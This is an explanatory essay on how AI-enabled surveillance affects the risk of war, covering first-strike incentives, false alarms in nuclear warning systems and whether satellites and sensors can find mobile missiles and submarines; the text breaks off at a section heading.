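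Some people want to use surveillance to prevent mass destruction by individuals and small groups. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial, and some have done moderate harm. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only a few people wanted to use one, punishing them afterwards would not save the cities they had destroyed.

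Bostrom argues that general protection against such inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases already in place before anyone made the discovery. People could not review that much data alone, so machines would have to pick out suspicious behaviour. He does not claim to know that a black ball exists, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. He also suggests narrower precautions against particular dangers, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines.

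*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development may not be inevitable. The first objection is reassuring only if a catastrophe requires many people. If one person in 100 million wanted to cause one, about 80 of the world's 8 billion people would.

Universal surveillance of individuals would not by itself prevent wars between states, because governments would still control their armies. Bostrom treats weapons that reward striking first as a different kind of black ball, for which he recommends stronger ways of resolving international disputes.

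In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan warns that a totalitarian world government could last for a very long time. He argues that totalitarian regimes have tended to weaken when less committed leaders took over and when people could see that life was better in freer countries. A totalitarian world government would have no freer countries beside it, and surveillance could help it identify opponents early. Universal surveillance might therefore reduce the risk of war but increase the risk of lasting tyranny.

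China provides some evidence of how surveillance helps a government stay in control. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news-based records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government records of 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. They compared each prefecture, a unit of local government, over time while allowing for changes across the country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police purchases of this AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 when they used local weather to isolate unrest less likely to reflect other local conditions.

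They also tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Places that had bought more police AI might already differ from others, so they again used weather. Weather that normally encourages unrest had a smaller effect where the police had previously bought more facial-recognition AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, showed no similar effect. This supports the view that the police technology itself helped to suppress unrest, though the researchers do not conclude that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

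A government can gain more control without making its people safer. Fewer protests could mean that people have fewer grievances or that they are more afraid of the police. The study measures neither this fear nor whether residents became safer from crime or official abuse. A system that served Bostrom's purpose would stop mass murderers without helping rulers suppress peaceful opposition. The Chinese evidence concerns protests and political demands, so it cannot show whether facial recognition would stop a small group planning a catastrophe.

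## Theories of how better surveillance causes war

The satellites and drones that warn a government of an attack can also help it plan one. The best-known argument that better surveillance could cause war is based on this double use. Other arguments apply even to sensors that only give warning, because a government may misread their data or take precautions that frighten its rival.

### Weapons that can no longer hide

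In the p × L model, a government strikes first if p, the chance that its rival will attack, times L, its loss from a surprise attack, exceeds F, its loss if it strikes first. Much of F comes from retaliation, so F falls if surveillance helps the government destroy most of its rival's weapons before the rival can fire them. If L is 100, cutting F from 60 to 20 lowers the value of p above which the government strikes first from 0.60 to 0.20.

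Better warning has the opposite effect because it lowers L, but the same satellites may lower both L and F. The net effect depends on which loss falls by the larger proportion. If warning cuts L from 100 to 70, the government becomes more patient only if F stays above 42. If F falls to 20, the threshold drops from 0.60 to about 0.29.

The state under surveillance also has more reason to strike first. An attack could now destroy most of its arsenal, so its own L rises. If L goes from 100 to 150 and F stays at 60, its threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.40. It may also raise its estimate of p, because it knows its rival has more to gain from attacking. Strategists call this the pressure to "use or lose" nuclear weapons.

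*Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a 2020 study by Hersman, Younis and colleagues for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives North Korea as an example. If its leaders believed the United States could track and destroy their mobile missiles, they might treat any American reconnaissance aircraft in their airspace as a threat to those missiles, whatever its real mission. The study accepts that transparency stabilises relations between great powers whose forces could survive an attack.

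Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that after finding the missiles, an attacker would still have to track every launcher across a large country at once, send the positions to its own weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. The danger does not depend entirely on whether AI could make that possible, because a government that wrongly believes its missiles are exposed has the same reason to fire early as one whose missiles really are.

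A threatened state can also respond long before any crisis. SIPRI thinks China is expanding its nuclear arsenal partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons, which will probably become more autonomous. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine included drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons, and Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. A larger arsenal makes a first strike less tempting to the rival, though it may start an arms race. Adding to the list of reasons for using nuclear weapons, however, creates more ways for a conventional war to become nuclear.

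### The fear of losing too quickly

AI can speed up conventional war by helping armies find targets, coordinate their forces and choose responses. A government facing such an army may fear that it will be defeated or lose its leaders before it can decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It could then adopt launch on warning, or authorise officers in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Both measures make it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation, but they remove checks that might catch a false alarm.

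Other fast weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, create similar pressure. Horowitz thinks AI is different because leaders may also trust it too much, and people in a hurry rely more on quick, intuitive judgements. Keeping a human in the loop may not solve this. *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (Johnson, 2020) cites psychological research showing that people tend to make less effort when they share a task with a machine, much as they do when they share it with other people. An officer and a program working together may therefore catch fewer mistakes than expected.

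Horowitz argues that a faster defeat in a conventional war need not destroy a nuclear-armed state's ability to retaliate, or change its plans much, since such states already plan for the possibility of losing at short notice. Horowitz allows an exception where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because an attack on one could then disable the other.

The danger also varies with how each country controls its weapons. According to SIPRI, China and India typically store warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime, so their leaders would have more time to discover a mistake. In France, Russia and the United States one leader can order a launch, while China may require a collective decision. A second person with real authority might question a machine's assessment that the first had accepted, unless both relied on the same summary.

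### Provocation, entanglement and overload

Leaders can also cause escalation by accident while only trying to find out what is happening. Hersman and colleagues describe three ways this can happen, which they call provocation, entanglement and information complexity.

Provocation begins when one state sends a sensor into or near another's territory. The second state cannot tell whether the first is watching for an attack or preparing one, so it may respond as if an attack were coming. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. Iran claimed that the drone had entered its airspace, which US officials denied. The United States reportedly planned to strike Iranian military sites in response, but the president called off the strikes at the last minute.

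Drones may make such clashes more common, because governments are more willing to send them, and to shoot them down, when no crew is at risk. But a government also has less to avenge when nobody has died. Intrusions into computer networks may be harder to interpret than drone flights, because the techniques for copying data from a command network resemble those for disabling it, and an intruder who came to spy can add destructive software later.

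Entanglement can make it hard to tell what an attack or a sensor is for. Until the mid-1980s, America's early-warning satellites were used only to detect nuclear missile launches. The United States then gave them conventional tasks as well, for reasons of cost and flexibility. Some Chinese experts have argued that in a conventional war China should consider acting against these satellites so that its missiles could hit targets in the region. If China did so, American leaders might conclude that it was blinding them before a nuclear strike.

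Even a defensive radar can cause this problem. The United States deployed the THAAD missile-defence system in South Korea to intercept North Korean missiles, but China fears that the system's radar could gather data on Chinese missile tests and weaken its nuclear deterrent. If China attacked the radar during a crisis, the United States would have to judge whether China was trying to weaken South Korea's defences or shift the nuclear balance. Separate systems for nuclear and conventional missions would make China's aim clearer, but Hersman and colleagues doubt that governments can still separate them, because the United States depends on the shared systems in any conventional war.

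When information is too complex for leaders to absorb in the time available, they may be unable to decide, or may decide based on what they already believed. Leaders who distrust new technology may ignore a correct report, while enthusiasts may accept a wrong one that nobody can check.

The Suez crisis shows how unrelated reports can seem to form a pattern. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the British and French attack on Egypt and an uprising in Hungary, American commanders heard that unidentified jets were over Turkey, that 100 Soviet fighters were over Syria, that a British bomber had been shot down there and that a Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles. According to Bracken (1988), in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, the jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president as he returned from Moscow, the bomber had suffered a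 mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise. A White House aide, General Andrew Goodpaster, reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

The coincidence itself seemed like evidence of an attack. But a network that monitors 1,000 things, each with a 1% chance of looking suspicious on a given night, will produce about ten suspicious reports a night when nothing is wrong. If AI allows it to monitor 10,000, it will produce about 100. Leaders who receive only the suspicious reports cannot tell how common such a cluster is. Software could help by recording how often similar clusters have appeared without an attack.

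Training may help too. Hersman and colleagues cite experiments in which computer games with personal feedback reduced six common biases by more than 30% immediately and by more than 20% up to three months later. Leaders in a nuclear crisis would be under far more stress than the players were.

Monitoring is more likely to calm a crisis if the rival knows about it and has reason to tolerate it, so a satellite may reassure a rival in cases where a hidden sensor would provoke it. Officials may already understand this, because participants in CSIS's crisis exercises often gave more weight to concerns about intrusion than to the extra information.

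### When precautions look like threats

In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the east coast of the United States, where they could have hit bomber bases and Washington with very little warning. The US Navy's underwater listening network tracked them. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually moved aircraft to other airfields, partly to show Moscow that it had noticed. Soviet sensors apparently detected the response almost immediately, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions.

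Bracken uses the episode to argue that the American and Soviet warning systems had in effect become one system, in which each side's sensors detected the other's precautions. In 1978 this helped, because the Soviets understood the message and withdrew their submarines. In a crisis, Soviet leaders might have taken the bombers' movements for preparations to attack and moved more of their own forces, which American sensors would have detected in turn. So although sensors slow Schelling's spiral of fear when they show bombers parked at their bases, they can speed it up when they show bombers dispersing.

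Bracken draws a parallel with the summer of 1914, when European armies mobilised according to plans that worked as intended. Each army's mobilisation gave the others a reason to mobilise, and political leaders could not reverse the process. Machines that detect a rival's movements and recommend a response more quickly would leave diplomats less time to intervene between one step and the next.

More surveillance can also show what a rival is not doing. A Soviet analyst who saw American bombers disperse while submarines stayed in port could infer that the alert was limited. Such inferences are harder during a high alert, when headquarters receive far more reports. Commanders also relax some of the usual checks so that forces can respond quickly. Bracken thinks the layers of checks had made war from a single fault very unlikely in peacetime, but he worries about several faults during a crisis.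 Podvig (2025), writing on Soviet and Russian nuclear incidents, likewise expects false alarms to be significantly more dangerous during a crisis.

Governments could agree in advance to explain some of their movements. Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous systems under which states would share information about deployments and accidents. He models it on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which he thinks reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and he expects the new agreement to work best in peacetime.

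### Whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents in complex systems after the 1979 failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains its two main ideas. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot immediately understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part quickly affects many others. Perrow argued that a system with both will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, which he called "normal accidents".

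Extra safeguards can make such a system worse, because they add parts that may interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A second sensor in a warning system could cause similar trouble if it made operators less careful with the first.

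The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety*. One of his cases, which the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) quotes, took place at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. While crews were putting nuclear warheads on missiles at surrounding launch sites, the base launched an Atlas missile in a test it had scheduled before the crisis. Neither the alert nor the test was a malfunction, but a Soviet observer who knew about the warheads and not the test could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

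Supporters of a rival view, high reliability theory, point to organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices they recommend, including independent back-up channels, constant training, a strong safety culture and learning from near-misses. They also recommend giving authority to the people closest to the danger so that they can act fast. In nuclear forces, this makes war less likely if it lets officers cancel an alarm without asking, but more likely if it lets them launch without asking.

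Dulac and colleagues criticise both theories. The usual examples of high reliability, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, are safe largely because they are loosely coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake. The carriers that researchers observed in peacetime could postpone flights in bad weather, but a president with missiles on the way cannot postpone the decision on how to respond. Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning back-up parts and procedures. Engineers can also simplify a system or make it more loosely coupled. A nuclear command could, for example, require a separate human decision before an alarm puts bombers on alert, or cancel test launches whenever it raises its alert level.

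Close calls do not settle the argument, because an incident that ended safely may show either that the safeguards work or that they nearly failed. Sagan called this "the catch 22 of close calls", as a Hudson Institute paper explains. The US Defense Department's own assessment of the Cuban crisis, which Johns Hopkins APL quotes, praised the military's "exemplary degree of professional competence and skill". Sagan was less complimentary, but he did not blame incompetence. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which he concludes that the military had done worse than people knew, but still better than they should have expected.

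A safe record is evidence against only the highest estimates of the risk of war. Suppose there had been 20 serious and independent close calls. The chance that all 20 would end safely is about 12% if each had a 10% chance of leading to war, 82% if each had a 1% chance, and 98% if each had a 0.1% chance. Twenty safe outcomes are therefore some evidence against the 10% figure, but they barely help to choose between 1% and 0.1%.

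### When rivals mean different things by deterrence

Even a perfectly reliable surveillance system could mislead its users if they misunderstood the other side's intentions. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that such misunderstanding is likely between Russia and the West. Western governments usually understand deterrence as preventing an attack by threatening a response. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "holding back" or "restraining", and includes active military and non-military steps, in peacetime and war, to limit what an opponent can do. Russia's 2024 policy also calls for keeping opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of any retaliation.

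Russia might move missile launchers out of their bases to discourage NATO from intervening in a war, and Russian planners may regard this as restraint. A Western program that has learned to treat such movements as preparation for an attack would give them a high threat score, and Western leaders might put their own forces on alert. A Russian program could then report the alert as evidence that NATO was about to intervene. Both programs would have detected the other side's actions correctly, so faster or more accurate sensors would not clear up the misunderstanding.

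Human analysts already make this kind of mistake. Zatsepina cites Western claims that Russia plans to use small nuclear weapons because it thinks the United States lacks comparable ones to respond with. Specialists on the Russian military find no such reasoning in its doctrine and attribute Russia's confidence to its belief that the United States has less at stake in wars near Russia's borders. A program trained on the mistaken analyses could repeat the error while appearing more objective than the analysts.

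She explains how AI could make such misunderstandings worse but does not show that it has. She describes the article as conceptual and makes no empirical claims about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. She also discusses researchers who expect AI to help leaders explore a rival's motives and the limits it will not let others cross. She replies that the stabilising uses of AI require transparent programs, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have. That is convincing for a shared monitoring system, but a government acting alone could use AI to test several interpretations of a Russian movement, including the one a Russian planner would give, without trusting Moscow.

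### When militaries are likely to be cautious

Many of these arguments assume that governments will give important tasks to machines that do not work well. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, doubts that they usually will. Armed forces test their equipment, and a warning program that makes serious mistakes is ineffective as well as dangerous. Commanders also want to control their most destructive weapons themselves. This caution could fail if leaders overestimated how well a program worked, so he asks how their trust in AI is likely to change.

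Horowitz expects trust in the technology to pass through three stages. At first, people expect more of it than it can deliver. Automation bias is most dangerous at this stage because officers may believe a false alarm. After disappointments or accidents, people trust the technology too little, even as it improves. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to faster-firing ones that already worked well, which probably hurt their army. In a warning centre, officers at this stage might ignore a program that had correctly identified an alarm as false. With experience, trust comes to match performance. Horowitz adds that slightly too little trust could be useful in missile warning because it would protect against automation bias.

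Nuclear warning may never reach the last stage, because without real attacks, crews cannot learn how often a program would miss one. AI also changes quickly, so an update could replace a program before its users learn its weaknesses. Horowitz notes that some technologies do not follow this pattern, and that an accident can reverse adoption.

His main prediction is that, other things being equal, states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. They can wait for human confirmation, while a state that expects to lose its arsenal or its leaders has more reason to automate. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan will find automation more tempting than the United States does.

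This conclusion is less reassuring than it first appears, because AI surveillance could weaken a state's confidence in its second strike. Excellent American tracking could push North Korea to automate even if the United States avoids automation itself, and American caution would then give little protection against a North Korean error. Horowitz accepts that surveillance will become a greater danger if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume. He illustrates expert opinion with a 2017 survey, and AI has since progressed much faster than its average respondent expected.

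Russia is a difficult case for the theory. It has a large and varied nuclear arsenal, yet it has reportedly developed Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that could operate autonomously. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weaker conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but the theory predicts very little if every exception can be explained by some other insecurity. A fair test would measure each state's confidence in its second strike before looking at what it had automated.

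The prediction would be weakened if a state with secure forces let software confirm an attack without human review, or if vulnerable states consistently left that task to people. The type of government may matter more. Horowitz and Johnson suggest that authoritarian leaders may automate because they distrust their own officers. India would be a useful comparison because it has an elected government and a fairly small arsenal. If India automated less than Russia did, despite having more reason to fear for its second strike, distrust of officers would explain the difference better than Horowitz's theory.

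## Technical estimates of whether AI can find hidden missiles and submarines

Horowitz expects states to automate more when they doubt their second-strike capability, so it matters whether AI can find the weapons that provide it. Attackers know where missile silos are, and silos offer less protection than they once did. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) estimates that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and 80% in 2017. A government that does not want to depend on launch on warning therefore needs weapons that an attacker cannot locate.

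The hidden weapons that AI might find are mainly submarines and mobile launchers, large vehicles that carry and fire missiles. *The Standstill Conundrum* (Gottemoeller, 2021) explains that Russia and China, as land powers, have relied mostly on mobile launchers, which keep moving and can hide in places such as the forests of the Russian taiga.

### Finding all of them at once

Horowitz pointed out that an attacker would have to track the whole force at once, because any surviving weapons could fire back. Much of the debate underestimates how hard that is, according to a proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*.

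If an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each of 20 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99% increases the chance of destroying all 20 to 82%, but with 100 launchers the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. In practice the outcomes would not be fully independent, because a trick that hides one launcher may hide many.

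### How far a launcher can get between looks

Most sensors see a launcher only from time to time. Between sightings, it could be anywhere in a circle around its last known position, with an area of π × (speed × time unseen)². The table uses an assumed speed of 60 km/h.

| Time unseen | Greatest distance travelled | Area of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 km | 3 square km |
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 314 square km |
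| 24 minutes | 24 km | 1,810 square km |
| 60 minutes | 60 km | 11,310 square km |

Roads usually make the search easier. On a single road, a launcher unseen for ten minutes must be somewhere along a 20 km stretch, and that stretch grows only in proportion to the time it goes unseen. A dense road network or firm open ground lets the launcher reach more of the full circle. Mountains limit where a heavy vehicle can drive, but they also block a radar's view.

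A launcher that enters a tunnel with several exits may come out of any of them hours later. In 2018 researchers used commercial satellite images to identify North Korea's Sakkanmol base, where tunnels house missile trucks (KETR, 2018). Finding a tunnel entrance does not show how many trucks are inside. With nine convincing decoys for each launcher, an attacker would have to follow ten vehicles instead of one. Bad weather hides launchers from cameras but not from radar.

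Tracking errors also accumulate. Suppose software has a 98% chance of matching the right launcher from one look to the next. If the looks are 24 minutes apart, the chance that it has followed the same launcher throughout falls to about 55% after 30 looks, or 12 hours.

### How often satellites can look

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of Lieber and Press's work. To see how much had changed, Lieber and Press mapped North Korea's roads and calculated what share of them radar satellites could see. On a typical useful pass, a satellite could see 90% of the roads. If the United States and its close allies shared data from their 20 military and intelligence radar satellites, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes.

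They then added drones to the analysis. Four drones flying 80 km outside North Korea could watch 54% of the roads. Four stealthy drones inside the country could identify suspicious vehicles on 84% of the roads within five minutes of an alert from another sensor. Together, the two groups could cover 97% of the roads.

These percentages describe how much road the sensors could see, which is different from the chance of recognising a launcher. They also assume that the drones survive and that other sensors tell them where to look. Lieber and Press acknowledge that 24 minutes might be enough for a launcher to move between shelters, although its crew would have little margin for error. Russia, which has about 140 times North Korea's area, would be much harder to watch.

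Carr and MacDonald, two MIT researchers, objected in 2018 that Lieber and Press had listed improvements in sensors without comparing them with improvements in hiding. MacDonald made part of that comparison in his doctoral thesis (2021). He simulated radar satellites tracking launchers and found that the task would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Countermeasures that are cheap or already available could defeat such a system. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) added that earlier studies had implicitly assumed that crews would operate their launchers badly. He concluded that simple changes in how crews operate the launchers would keep them safe today.

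Satellites are getting cheaper, which could weaken the argument that satellite surveillance would cost too much. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study of a system of 21 large radar satellites. Building the system and running it for 20 years would have cost $66–95 billion, and it would have imaged a given area only 20–40% of the time. Imaging the area 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each.

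The saving is smaller than those prices suggest. Each small radar surveys about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as a large one, so doing the same work would take about 100 small radars, together costing $0.5–1 billion. But 100 satellites would pass over a given place more often than one and be harder to destroy. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could provide persistent coverage of the Earth's surface.

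Cameras are less of a threat. The American company Planet has 21 high-resolution satellites that can photograph a given place about six times a day, and it plans to raise that to as many as 30 times. But the cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which coincide only about 30% of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have photographed all four in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

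### Recognising a launcher

No team of analysts could search that many images before the launchers moved again. *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as separating signal from noise, which machine learning is unusually good at. But launchers are very rare among vehicles, so the low base rate is a problem here too. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a program mistaking only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could report about 100 false targets for each real one. This would happen if there were a million other vehicles for every launcher. In a remote area with 10,000 other vehicles per launcher, the same program would report only one false target for each real one.

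Software can also fail in conditions that differ from its training. Experimental US Air Force software had learned to recognise a single missile seen at an angle. When testers gave it data on several missiles seen from almost overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. Image recognition has improved since journalists reported that test in 2021, but engineers still cannot train or test software on hiding methods that a rival keeps secret until war.

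AI might help an attacker more by speeding up engineering. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make large satellite networks cheap enough for the United States or China to find most launchers even after they left their bases. The blogger accepts that a defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but expects an attacker with better AI to adapt faster. The argument is qualitative and depends on one country gaining a large lead in AI. The blogger also concedes that the need for physical experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed up the work.

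An attacker that finds a launcher may still fail to destroy it, because long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive and the launcher may move in that time. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need several dozen nuclear warheads to cover everywhere that one launcher with a choice of roads could reach. Sending new directions to a missile in flight would reduce that number, but the United States has avoided building this ability into its nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with the signal.

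In peacetime, Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers at known bases, so the more immediate danger may be that satellites detect preparations to move them. A government that believed war was imminent could then be tempted to attack before the launchers left.

### Listening for submarines

A submarine is slower than a launcher but has far more room to hide. A day after it was last located, a submarine moving at 5 knots (about 9 km/h) could be anywhere in roughly 155,000 square km of sea. Light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so navies search mainly by listening.

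Underwater microphones, called hydrophones, pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. A computer estimates a sound's direction from the times it reaches different hydrophones, and searches for steady tones that waves, marine animals and other ships don't produce. From the 1950s the United States laid a network of hydrophones on the seabed, connected by cable to computers on shore. Aircraft and attack submarines then followed up possible detections. According to Lieber and Press, American forces trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during some periods of the Cold War.

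Quieter submarines are much harder to find. In the simplest case, the power of a sound falls with the square of distance, so a submarine that gives off a hundredth as much sound can be heard only a tenth as far away. The searcher then needs 100 times as many hydrophones to cover the same area. In the real ocean, differences in temperature and pressure bend sound, so some sounds carry a very long way while some places near the source are almost silent.

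Machine learning can help recognise faint patterns, rule out whales and merchant ships, and combine weak signals from many hydrophones, but it cannot recover information that the noise has destroyed. With a basic detector of steady sound, a signal half as strong takes about four times as long to detect with the same confidence, and the submarine keeps moving in the meantime. AI could also steer underwater drones that follow a submarine for weeks or months. If a drone kept up, the navy would not have to search for the submarine again, but it would still have to find it the first time.

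Other sensors have short ranges or work only in special conditions. A fast submarine near the surface makes waves 10 to 20 cm high, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. Fetter and Sankaran report that a submarine moving at 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

Magnetic sensors measure the distortion that a submarine's steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Some quantum sensors can measure fields 50 billion times weaker than the Earth's. However, the distortion fades with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive would have at most ten times the range. Natural variation in the field may also hide the signal.

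Critics think Lieber and Press overstated the danger to submarines. The physicist Saperstein objected that they had not shown any significant threat to submarines deep in the oceans. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, likewise found no technically valid basis for doubting the survival of the American fleet. The criticism is partly fair. Lieber and Press calculated coverage for launchers, but for submarines they listed promising technologies and accepted that the outcome was too uncertain to predict.

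Lieber and Press's historical evidence is better. The Soviet Union learned in the late 1960s that the United States was tracking its submarines, and took more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. This shows that a fleet can be exposed for years and still recover. Lieber and Press add that new American submarines will have to evade whatever sensors rivals develop over the next 30 to 40 years.

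The risk is greater for some countries than for others. In 2017, Chinese submarines were still so noisy that experts thought China would need decades to build ones that could survive. A state that keeps only one missile submarine at sea is also more vulnerable, because its rival has only one to find.

Recent assessments have not settled whether AI can find hidden missiles and submarines. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warn that sensors, AI and precise conventional weapons may together endanger mobile nuclear forces. They think rivals might use the same technologies to restore the balance, although it is not yet clear how. ChinaTalk's discussion of nuclear weapons treats AI that makes the oceans transparent only as a future possibility.

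### Using AI to hide

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help those who hide and deceive as much as those who search. Fetter and Sankaran give examples that support this view. They say generative AI could produce false radio messages that are hard to tell from real ones, and they think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

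A hider can also exploit the way neural networks classify images. Changes too small for a person to notice can cause a network to mislabel an image. Changes designed to fool one network often fool others, so the hider doesn't need to know how the rival's software works. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against such changes. Much of this research uses digital images, and disguising a real vehicle from several types of sensor at once would be harder.

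Missiles can be disguised effectively without AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked exactly like a common lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. But if the disguise had worked, an attacker would have had reason to treat ordinary lorries as targets.

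Hiders have an advantage because only a few of their weapons need to survive. But searchers are often richer, and Lieber and Press point out that many countermeasures create new weaknesses. A launcher crew that uses its radio less is harder to find but easier to cut off from its commanders. Launchers that avoid coastal roads escape the drones offshore but crowd into a smaller area inland.

Fetter and Sankaran conclude that technologically advanced and determined states can protect their forces, while Lieber and Press expect poorer states to struggle. These conclusions are compatible, but countries such as North Korea are harder to judge. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that Russia or China might help North Korea fool American software.

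### How states react to the fear of being found

A state cannot be sure how well its rival's sensors work. Lieber and Press note that a hidden force could become vulnerable without its owner knowing. This uncertainty could also lead a government to believe wrongly that its rival has found its weapons, which would create the same pressure to "use or lose" them.

*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes some strategists' argument that even a vulnerable arsenal deters attack. In the earlier example of 20 launchers, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each would still face a 64% chance that at least one survived. That risk should discourage an attacker who could choose peace instead. It is less reassuring for the defender, who could expect to lose 19 of the 20 launchers in an attack.

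The clearest evidence that states react to being tracked comes from the Soviet Union, which moved its missile submarines to protected waters near its own territory after discovering that the United States was tracking them. Pakistan has reportedly moved nuclear weapons along ordinary roads in unarmoured civilian vehicles to avoid detection, according to The National Interest's *North Korea's New ICBMs*. This makes the weapons harder to find but leaves them less protected against theft and accidents. The same article interprets North Korea's use of deception in its second ICBM test as a sign that it worried about the survival of its arsenal.

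These reactions predate the latest advances in AI, but the search for mobile missiles now involves AI directly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes how the United States, China and Russia use this search to learn how to combine AI with their sensors and weapons. North Korea already has more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles and has prepared to build many more, according to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a "Juche-Oriented" Nuclear Triad?* (2026). More launchers would make its force harder to track. But most of the new missiles will probably carry conventional warheads, so fear of surveillance is unlikely to be the only reason for building them.

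## Statistics and cases on satellites and treaty monitoring

States hide weapons from satellites, but satellites may still discourage attacks that cannot be concealed. Early and Gartzke (2021) tested this in *Spying from Space* using data on pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. They studied militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Disputes with many casualties were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did.

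The two political scientists compiled their own data on which countries owned the satellites. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they report that satellite owners were less likely to be attacked in major disputes, even after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They call the difference statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but the article gives no percentage, and the difference could still be small.

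They attribute the effect to the openness of satellite surveillance. Most spying stops working once a government discovers it, because the government can expel the spy or repair the computer network. A satellite keeps taking photographs even though everyone knows it is there, and interfering with it could start a war. An attacker therefore knows that others will notice its preparations, which eases the fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

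Satellites also help attackers choose targets. Early and Gartzke reply that a military advantage both sides know about usually leads to concessions instead of war. This fits Fearon's theory of bargaining, but the resulting peace may be harsh. If a state gave up territory without a fight because its rival's satellites had exposed its defences, the loss would not appear in a count of high-casualty disputes.

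### Satellites, wealth and nuclear weapons

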